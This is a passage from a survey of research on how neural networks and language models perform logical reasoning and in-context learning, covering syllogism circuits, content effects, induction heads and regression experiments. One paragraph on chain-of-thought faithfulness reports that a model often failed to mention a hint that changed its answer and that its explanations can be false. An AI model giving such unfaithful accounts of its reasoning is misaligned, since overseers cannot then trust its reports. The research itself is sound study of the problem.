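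Trying these arguments would also test the method of reading bands. A band's features are only those shared by the training arguments in it. The input unit for "not" in the conclusion is still connected to the hidden units, and an unfamiliar argument might push a hidden unit out of its usual band. If the network correctly rejected "therefore not B", the reported rule would be incomplete even though it fits all the training arguments.

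Berkeley took the bands as suggestive evidence that connectionist networks are symbolic systems, at least if "symbol" is defined broadly. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls this kind of conclusion premature. Recordings have the same limitation as probes, so a causal test would be useful. One could hold unit 8 at 0.82 while the network processed an argument with "or", and see whether the network treated it as an argument with "not both".

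### Statistical shortcuts in logic problems

The 1995 network had seen only a small part of the possible arguments, but a network can also learn the wrong procedure from training problems drawn from the whole range. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Each problem gave some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, such as "if happy and careful, then kind". BERT had to decide whether a further statement about her followed. The problems used 5 to 30 adjectives and needed up to six steps of inference.

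Forward chaining can solve any of these problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are already among the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT could in principle do this. They set its weights by hand so that the first of its 12 layers sorted the input and later layers each carried out one round of chaining. This version solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

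They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on problems generated in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program chose facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. In the "answers first" method, it decided at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method could generate any problem in the class, and each training set came from a pool of 560,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps each problem needed.

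| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, slightly modified | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

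Forward chaining would work equally well however the program had chosen the problems, so BERT must have learnt something else. One shortcut was to count the rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to follow when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 92.7 per cent of the "rules first" problems with 80 rules. When the researchers balanced the training set so that the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer, accuracy on the longest "answers first" problems rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent.

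It is impractical to remove all such clues. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the problems with a certain feature have the answer "true", where *p* is more than half. To balance them, one has to discard most of the true ones and keep only 2(1 − *p*) of the total, which means generating

1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many problems to begin with. For problems with 15 facts, *p* was 0.908, so the researchers would have needed more than five times as many. Among those whose rules also had a certain average length, *p* was 0.975, which requires 20 times as many. Adding a particular number of rules raised *p* to 0.991 and the requirement to about 56 times.

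These results are consistent with BERT doing some chaining. A network that chained for two or three steps and then guessed from the statistics would produce much the same figures as the second row of the table, but it would not have learnt a procedure that works for any number of steps.

Later models do much better on logic problems, though they were tested on different problem sets, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 language models on syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate classes of things with words such as "all", "some" and "no". Some of the models, but not all, judged the logical form perfectly. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) notes that models which write out their reasoning have also reached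 top scores at international mathematics competitions. But BERT also had nearly perfect scores on familiar problems, so researchers have looked inside models to find out how they reach their answers.

### Completing a syllogism by suppressing a letter

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, one of the smaller versions of GPT-2, continues this text:

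"All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are"

They counted the model as correct if it rated C as more likely than B. To find which parts of the model produce this preference, they replaced the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then ran the model on the altered text, inserted activity from the intact text one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for C each component restored.

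In the circuit the researchers found, some attention heads first raise the score for B, the wrong answer, because B came after "all A are" earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and one head uses this to lower B's score. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C scores higher than B. Ablating the heads in this circuit weakened the model's preference for C, while ablating all the other heads instead left the model performing as well as before. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "each ... is" in place of "all ... are".

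Kim and colleagues point out that human experts, by contrast, would apply a rule of inference. To see why the difference matters, suppose a simple program crosses out every letter that has occurred twice and writes the one that is left. In the text above, it crosses out A and B and writes C, which is valid. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it again writes C, although only B follows. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that valid conclusions from models trained only to predict text can likewise be by-products of circuits that copy earlier patterns or suppress repeated names.

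GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was also uneven, ranging from 4 to 84 per cent across 15 valid forms of syllogism. It completed 67 per cent of the "all ... all" syllogisms correctly. The same circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored at least 60 per cent. Two newer small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, correctly completed every "all ... all" syllogism that used letters as terms. They also suppressed the repeated term, though Qwen did so at a different position in the text.

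### Finding the right rule among several

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a mechanism that looks more like the use of a rule. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. After seeing a few worked examples, the model has to find the truth value of C by writing a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has nine billion parameters, wrote the proof correctly about 83 per cent of the time.

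The researchers concentrated on the first letter of the proof, because that is where the model's mistakes began. If the question is about E instead of C, the first letter should be D instead of A. They recorded activity while the model processed the question about E, inserted it into single attention heads during the question about C, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from A to D. The heads that mattered fell into four groups:

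- Some find the rule that leads to the letter in the question.
- Some carry information about that rule to the end of the text.
- Some attend to the facts that the rule needs.
- Some select the letter to write.

To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers let 13 of them work normally from the question onwards and froze all the others at their activity for the question about E. The model kept 94 per cent of its usual preference for the correct letter. When they also froze any one of the four groups, the preference either almost disappeared or reversed.

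They also swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer. They ran the model on the swapped text and copied only the signals that attention heads use to recognise what is at each position into the original run. This most affected the heads that find the rule, and it weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. These results are what one would expect if those heads look up the position of a rule.

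The 13 heads account only for the choice of one letter over another, in problems with a single template and five letters. The frozen heads still supplied everything the two texts had in common, including the worked examples and the format of a proof. A network also doesn't need separate stages to get the right answers. When the researchers trained transformers with only three layers on the same task, the models were almost always right, even though they mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the proof.

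Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a broader study with 11 kinds of logical rule and four newer models. The models had to answer "true" or "false" without writing any steps. A typical problem was "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". Layer by layer, the researchers replaced the activity for one part of the text with an average and measured how much the model's support for the correct answer fell. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same even when the formula came before the facts. The researchers also found signs that the middle layers look up each variable's truth value, as variable binding requires.

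Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which a model got both the original problem and a version with the opposite answer right. This was sensible, because a model that always answered "true" would get half of all problems right but never both members of a pair. With the facts first, Qwen3-14B got 87 per cent of the original problems and 77 per cent of the pairs right. Llama-3.1-8B got 64 per cent of the problems right but only 38 per cent of the pairs. The stages therefore describe successful runs, and the models may work differently when they fail.

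### Conclusions that sound true

To test whether a model judges arguments by their form, researchers can give it valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones. An example of the first kind is "All mammals are fish; all dogs are mammals; therefore all dogs are fish." An example of the second is "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some dogs are pets." Psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

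Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten language models on 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for two of the models, with and without written reasoning.

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
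|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Their measure of the content effect is the average advantage a model gets when belief and logic agree. For Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, it is

½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 percentage points

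The effect was about 21 points for Qwen3-14B, nearly all of it because the model rejected valid arguments with false conclusions. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the effect fell to less than 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B and less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

A model can show a content effect and still have a mechanism for logical form. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium also needed its letter circuit for syllogisms with ordinary words. The circuit was enough by itself to restore the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Other heads, which seem to carry knowledge of the world, apparently interfered. To check this, the researchers changed the first term (the "A" in "all A are B"), which shouldn't affect whether the model prefers C to B. On average, the change made almost no difference with letters, but with words it weakened the preference for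 the right answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in how models represent judgements of validity and truth. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. They found a second direction in the same way, using judgements of whether single statements were true or false. Adding or subtracting a direction in late layers, as appropriate, reversed nearly every judgement of the kind it came from.

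The directions for validity and truth had a similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was almost unrelated to the directions for two other yes-or-no judgements. Adding the truth direction also made models more likely to judge an argument valid. Some of the overlap may come from the answers themselves, since "valid" and "true" are related words and the directions work best in late layers, close to the output. But the overlap does affect the judgements, because the content effect shrank and accuracy improved when the researchers used a correction that separated the two directions.

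A 2026 competition built this problem into its scoring. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), entrants had to judge 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability, and their score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A program with 90 per cent accuracy and no content effect would score 90, but a content effect of 1 on the competition's scale would lower its score to about 53. FregeLogic itself combined a language model with formal verification, which checks the form of an argument by explicit symbolic steps.

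*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias often remained when models reasoned step by step. In one case, a model relied on the fact that birds are not cows, which has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows. The models in that test could write at most 512 tokens, while some of the models Bertolazzi and colleagues used were specially trained to write long chains of reasoning. This may partly explain the different results.

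### Whether written steps cause the answer

A language model's written steps become part of the text it processes next, so it can use them as a person uses notes. *Natural deduction in connectionist systems* (1994) similarly suggested that people's skill in logic may consist of recognising patterns in symbols on a page, without any rules encoded in the head. In its experiments, networks trained to construct simple proofs also constructed new ones, provided these resembled the proofs used in training.

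The steps a language model writes before an answer need not produce that answer. Suppose a model is given the premises "A implies B", "B implies C", "C implies D" and "A is true", and is asked whether D is true. It writes "A is true, so B is true. B is true, so C is true. C is true, so D is true", and answers "true". The steps may have led to the answer, or the answer may have been determined before the model wrote anything, and the model may then have produced the kind of text that usually precedes such an answer. The text would be the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't use it to tell them apart.

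Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the steps and letting the model carry on from the changed text:

- *Shortening.* The researcher cuts the text off after "B is true" and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same wherever she cuts, the model didn't need the later steps.
- *Corrupting.* She changes "B is true" to "B is false". If the answer changes too, the step had an influence on it.
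- *Rewording.* She paraphrases the steps. If the answer changes, something other than their meaning affected it.
- *Filling.* She replaces the steps with a row of dots. A model performs more computation when it processes more tokens, so this shows whether the extra computation alone is enough.

An unchanged answer is often ambiguous. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is shortened, this can show that it didn't need the removed steps, but it may still have used them when they were there. If the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have checked it against the premises and corrected the mistake. A researcher can detect that correction only if the model writes it down.

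Many programs choose tokens partly at random, so a test must also measure how often answers change when the steps stay the same. If 8 per cent of answers differ between two runs with the same steps and 30 per cent differ after a step is corrupted, the corruption accounts for only about 22 percentage points.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, led by Tamera Lanham, made all four kinds of change in 2023. The model relied heavily on its steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. Dots did not improve its answers as real steps did, and paraphrased steps worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit seemed to come from what the steps meant. On most tasks, larger models relied less on the written steps than smaller models did, possibly because a larger model can solve more of the problems without writing.

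The reasoning steps a model writes can influence its answer and still leave out part of what caused it. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. A model's explanation of its method can also be false, for instance if it describes carrying a digit when the model added the numbers another way.

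### Damaging the steps from inside

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that solved problems stated as facts and rules by writing a series of short steps. Each step named some known facts, a rule and the new fact that followed. They interfered with the attention heads that produce these steps instead of editing the text. The models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

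To find the heads responsible for these choices, the researchers altered the problem, for example by changing a rule's condition so that the rule no longer applied. They then inserted each head's activity from the original problem and measured how much the probability of the original choice increased. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting one head's activity raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

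They then switched off the roughly 3 per cent of each model's heads that had the largest effects. The models still wrote in the right format, but the proportion of correct steps fell almost to zero. Switching off the same number of heads at random did much less damage. On two standard sets of logic problems, the accuracy of the final answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to about the level of guessing, at 44.6 per cent with two options and 29.2 per cent with three.

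These results fit the view that the answers depended on the steps, but the same heads may also contribute to the answer directly. To test this, one could give the damaged model correct steps written by the intact one. If its answers recovered, that would mean the damage had harmed them by harming the steps. The heads also serve purposes other than deduction, since switching them all off harmed performance on a general-knowledge test more than switching off random heads did.

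### Training with and without proofs

Tong and colleagues generated more than 23 million logical statements with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They fine-tuned some models to write the proof before answering "true" or "false" and others to answer immediately. They trained both groups only on statements with proofs up to the median length, then compared them on statements that needed longer proofs.

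Writing a proof usually made models more accurate on varied statements with relatively short proofs, but less accurate on two narrower families of problems. In the first, a model only had to check whether a given statement appeared in a list of alternatives joined by "or". A model that answers directly can look for the statement, while a proof has to work through the list. The second family used versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these statements can be extremely long, and models with seven billion parameters were up to 50 percentage points less accurate when they wrote them out.

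Much of the loss came from proofs that never ended. The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong answers about whether a statement was true, but on the longest problems they often failed to reach an answer. Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simpler task, where a transformer had to decide whether one symbol came before another in a chain. All these models had learnt from ready-made proofs, so the results may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning through trial and error.

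Tong and colleagues also replayed the steps of the written proofs in Lean to check them separately from the answers. They found that a correct answer sometimes followed an invalid proof. In those cases the model's text had the form of a deduction, but a valid written deduction can't have produced the answer.

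## How language models continue a pattern

Much of what a language model writes, including proofs, repeats names and phrases from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned Marta Quill, a second "Marta" makes "Quill" a good guess for the next word. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in small transformers that makes such guesses, and they named its central attention head an induction head.

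Suppose that each word is one token and that the text so far is "fen dax lug fen". The mechanism makes "dax" more likely to come next, using two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so every position carries a mark for its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fen | dax | lug | fen |
| Mark from the first head | none | after fen | after dax | after lug |

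The second head is the induction head. The token at position 4 is "fen", so the head gives a high score to any position with the mark "after fen". Only position 2 has that mark. The head copies the token there, "dax", and raises the probability that "dax" comes next.

Attention heads convert their scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score. If position 2 scores 6 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of

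*e*<sup>6</sup> / (*e*<sup>6</sup> + 3) ≈ 0.993

and nearly everything the head brings in comes from there. A transformer with a single layer can't work this way, because the marks have to exist before the second head can use them.

### A thin kind of induction

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the name "induction head" by analogy with inductive reasoning. If "dax" followed "fen" once, it is more likely to do so again. This is induction only in a thin sense, because the head never forms a general claim such as "dax always follows fen", and one instance is enough. If "fen" has occurred four times before, followed three times by "dax" and once by "lug", and all four matches score equally, "dax" gets three-quarters of the weight and "lug" gets a quarter. The weights then match the observed frequencies, with no prior weight on any word.

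The mechanism also resembles a rule with variables: if A was followed by B, and A occurs again, expect B. The current token serves as A and the copied token as B, and both assignments change at the next position. Unlike the small network that couldn't copy *wo*, an induction head uses the same weights to compare any two tokens, so it works even on a repeated string of random tokens.

But the head applies only this rule. Given "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", a person continues with "wo". An induction head at "fe" has nothing to copy because "fe" has not appeared before, so completing the pattern requires another mechanism.

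### How much these heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier text in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when that probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

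The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period, and the in-context learning score improved sharply at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture to alter when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads also seemed to match text that was similar but not identical, which would make them useful for more than literal copying. For large models, however, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their case preliminary.

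*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two candidate explanations for in-context learning: induction heads and function-vector heads. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find the heads that produce it, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". They then replace one head's activity with its average from prompts with the right answers. If this makes the model more likely to answer a new question correctly, the head carries information about the task.

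Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and gave them ten examples of each task. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads behave partly like both types, so the researchers also removed induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

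The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Copying a name helps predict the 500th token of a story, but not the opposite of a word when the answer isn't in the prompt.

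Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt traced, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them during training.

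### Three accounts of learning from examples

Finding the heads that carry a task doesn't explain how a model works out the task from examples. The model may recognise a task from its training and apply it. It may weigh all the tasks that could have produced the examples, as Bayes' rule requires. Or it may run a small learning algorithm on the examples, such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. Researchers often compare these accounts on linear regression because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, they know the statistically natural answers.

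In the simplest version, each task is a number *w*, and each example consists of an *x* and a *y*, where *y* is *w* times *x* plus some noise. Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a new *x* of 3. Least squares gives 2 as the *w* that fits the examples best, so the predicted *y* is 6.

A Bayesian predictor also uses a prior. If *w* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the best estimate is

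*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 0.25) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.90

where Σ means adding up over the examples. The answer is then about 5.71. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

Now suppose that every task in training had a *w* of −1, 0.5 or 1.5. A predictor that has stored these three values gives each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / (2 × 0.25))

The squared errors add up to 1.25 for the value 1.5, 11.25 for 0.5 and 45 for −1. The value 1.5 therefore gets about 485 million times the weight of 0.5, the next best, and the answer is 4.5. This is also Bayesian prediction, but with a prior that allows only three tasks. The first two accounts therefore differ in which tasks the prior allows.

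Gradient descent can start with *w* = 0 and repeatedly add

learning rate × Σ*x*(*y* − *wx*)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375, approaching the least-squares value of 2. The ridge estimate lies between the fourth and fifth. With a learning rate of 1/5.25, the first step gives the ridge estimate exactly. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes other cases where gradient descent approximates the best Bayesian prediction. Both accounts can be true of one network, since gradient descent is a way of calculating the answer that Bayes' rule defines.

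Attention is well suited to this calculation. After one step from zero, the prediction for a new input *x*\* is

learning rate × Σ*y*(*x* × *x*\*)

An attention head can compute this sum if it scores each example by multiplying the old *x* by the new one, then multiplies each *y* by its score and adds the results. It has to skip the exponential that ordinary heads use. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues built an attention layer that performs such a step and showed that training can produce the same weights.

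### Separating the accounts

All three accounts predict nearly the same answer when the network has already stored the task and the prompt contains many examples. To tell them apart, researchers use tasks or numbers that weren't in the network's training data.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied how many tasks a transformer trained on. Each task was a list of eight numbers instead of a single *w*. With up to about 64 tasks, the network answered like a predictor that had stored them, and it did badly on new ones. With many more, it came close to ridge regression and could solve new tasks. The switch happened between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Further training moved the network towards the predictor with stored tasks below that point and towards ridge regression above it. Even above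 it, storing the tasks would have given a lower training error, so Bayesian prediction from the training tasks can't fully explain the result.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, a classification task and predictions about balls from urns. With an intermediate number of training tasks, a network first solved new tasks well, then switched to answering from the stored ones as training continued. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A long list of tasks is more complex than one general formula, so training favours the formula until there is enough data for the list's greater accuracy to outweigh its complexity. They modelled each network's outputs as a weighted average of the predictions from the list and the formula. This model had only three adjustable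 numbers and didn't use the networks' internal weights, but it predicted their outputs almost perfectly.

The prediction from gradient descent doesn't depend on the list of tasks. If every *y* in the prompt is ten times larger, each estimate of *w* and the answer are ten times larger too, so the average squared error should be 100 times larger. This can be checked against a test in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, where Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained a transformer on noiseless straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, with *a* and *b* between −1 and 1, then tested it with wider ranges. The last two columns of the table are calculated for comparison.

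| Range of *a* and *b* | Transformer's squared error | If answers scaled with the data | If the answer were always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.00008 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.0002 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0009 | 44.4 |

Least squares is exact in every row, because two noise-free points determine a line. So the transformer was not carrying out least squares or ordinary gradient descent in any general form, even though its answers were almost perfect in the range it had trained on.

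A Bayesian predictor that had learnt to expect values between −1 and 1 would also fail on larger ones. Shrinking the *y* values in each prompt to a standard size and scaling the answer back up should have largely corrected such a predictor, but when Naim and colleagues tried this, the network still failed. They attribute part of the failure to a final step that standardises the network's activity and so limits how large an answer can be. A network trained without that step still failed, and they think another cause is that attention concentrates on too few of the examples.

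Earlier results looked more favourable to a general algorithm. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported that a trained transformer stayed close to least squares when the researchers added noise or changed the distribution of inputs. But *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found that a network with one layer of simplified attention failed when that distribution changed. A single gradient step with a fixed learning rate would fail in the same way. The best rate depends on Σ*x*², so a network with a fixed rate is right only for inputs with about the same spread as those it trained on.

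Even within the training range, errors that match those of gradient descent are weak evidence that a network is running gradient descent. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a small trained network was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent, but it seemed too small to carry out four steps by the known method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows by construction that a transformer can calculate the least-squares answer without repeated steps.

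Bayesian prediction better describes what networks achieve on familiar kinds of problems. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on two families of regression tasks, one linear and one curved. After three or four examples, the transformer's predictions nearly matched those of the best Bayesian mixture of the two.

These networks learnt only small mathematical tasks, so they are indirect evidence about language models, which may combine the mechanisms these accounts describe. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) reports that large language models have separate attention heads for recognising a task and for learning it from the examples in the prompt. The first kind moves the model's activity into a region that corresponds to the task, and the second turns it towards the right answer within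 that region.

### Roles in place of tokens

A prompt such as "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" allows a more direct test for symbols, because the answer depends on which syllables match, not on what they are. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave such prompts to the language model Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two complete triples and one incomplete one, all made of random tokens in either an ABA or an ABB pattern. The model completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly.

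Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last token of each complete triple with the two before it. They record which one it matches, so both "ga" and "li" get the label A.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to these last tokens and predict that the next label is also A.
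- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token with the role A in the incomplete triple, which is "wo", and copy it.

To find the first two kinds, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

- ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe
- ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo

The first prompt follows the pattern ABA and the second follows ABB, but their complete triples end in the same tokens and the right answer to both prompts is "wo". If a head carries the token itself, inserting its activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "wo fe" and answer "fe", which is wrong for both original prompts. A few heads in early layers shifted the model towards "fe" when their activity was inserted at the last tokens of the complete triples. Other heads, in middle layers, did so when their activity was inserted at the end of the prompt.

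For retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped only the tokens in the incomplete triple, from "wo fe" to "fe wo", which changed the right answer from "wo" to "fe". Inserting the activity of certain late-layer heads from the swapped prompt moved the model towards "fe".

Ablation showed that the model needed all three kinds. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model before the probability fell that far. Random heads would have been a harder test, since the researchers had chosen the low-scoring heads for having the least influence.

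The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector scores, so function-vector heads, which matter most in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, may be doing something similar in other tasks.

The labels aren't purely abstract, however. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that the outputs grouped mainly by role but also retained some information about the particular token. They suggest that this information might help explain content effects in models' reasoning.

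### Swapping roles in small networks

Llama3-70B was already trained, so the experiment couldn't show why it had developed these heads. For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. Each prompt had one complete triple and the first two tokens of another. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but not the other two kinds.

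Li and Webb measured how much a network relied on roles by swapping them. They recorded its activity at the third token of the complete triple and averaged it over 1,000 ABA prompts, then did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should reflect only the pattern. For a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gave the other pattern's answer.

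They expected a network to rely on roles only if nothing easier worked, so in some training sets they provided an easier alternative by fixing the roles of a proportion of the tokens, half of which appeared only as A and half only as B. The flip rate was 98 per cent when no tokens had fixed roles and close to zero when all of them did, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts was near its maximum in both cases.

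A network trained on tokens with fixed roles could learn a shortcut. If the third token belongs to the A set, it answers with the first token of the incomplete triple, and otherwise with the second. Li and Webb tested for such shortcuts with prompts in which the two sets had exchanged roles, where a network using this shortcut would always answer wrongly. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks did well on the reversed prompts if no tokens had fixed roles during training, but failed if all of them did. With a much larger vocabulary, they did well in both cases.

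Passing the reversed-role test doesn't prove that the network compares tokens, because another shortcut would also pass. The network could choose whichever token of the incomplete triple comes from the same set as the third token. Exchanging the sets changes both tokens' memberships together, so this shortcut still gives the right answer. The flip rates for fixed-role tokens aren't independent of the test either, because Li and Webb measured them on reversed prompts too.

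Their other experiments don't have this problem. With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, the flip rate was 5 per cent for networks trained on the two patterns and 95 per cent for those trained on ten longer ones. The researchers measured this rate when each network first became accurate. With two patterns, the rate also rose from 0 per cent for a vocabulary of 50 to nearly 100 per cent for vocabularies of 500 or more.

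Vocabulary size might matter partly because a network with a small vocabulary could learn a lookup table. With 50 tokens, there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete triples, and two million training prompts would include each of them about 400 times, so the network could memorise which pattern each triple follows. With 10,000 tokens, there are nearly 200 million possible triples, and the same number of prompts would cover at most 1 per cent of them.

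The networks with small vocabularies later changed their solution. Their flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had levelled off. In a 12-layer network with a vocabulary of 50, this took about 6.5 times as many training steps as becoming accurate, and test scores alone would not have shown the change. A two-layer network with about half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96 per cent. Li and Webb think this network was too small for the statistical solution.

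Attention was unnecessary for the task. Li and Webb also trained multilayer perceptrons, which receive all the tokens side by side and have no attention heads. With a vocabulary of 10,000, all five had a flip rate of 100 per cent, although they needed about twice as many training steps as the transformers. As with the transformers, the rate fell as more tokens had fixed roles. The researchers don't know how these networks carry out the task. A high flip rate shows that a network has a signal for the pattern that works with many different tokens, but a single on-off signal would be enough to produce one. Every test token also came from the training vocabulary, so the networks didn't face the problem of a syllable whose weights had never changed.

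A second task required more than one such signal. A network given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with random tokens in place of the words, had to answer "tall". Li and Webb swapped the average activity for questions about the first pair with the average activity for questions about the second. Both a transformer and a plain network then gave the other person's attribute every time.

### Is a rotation symbolic?

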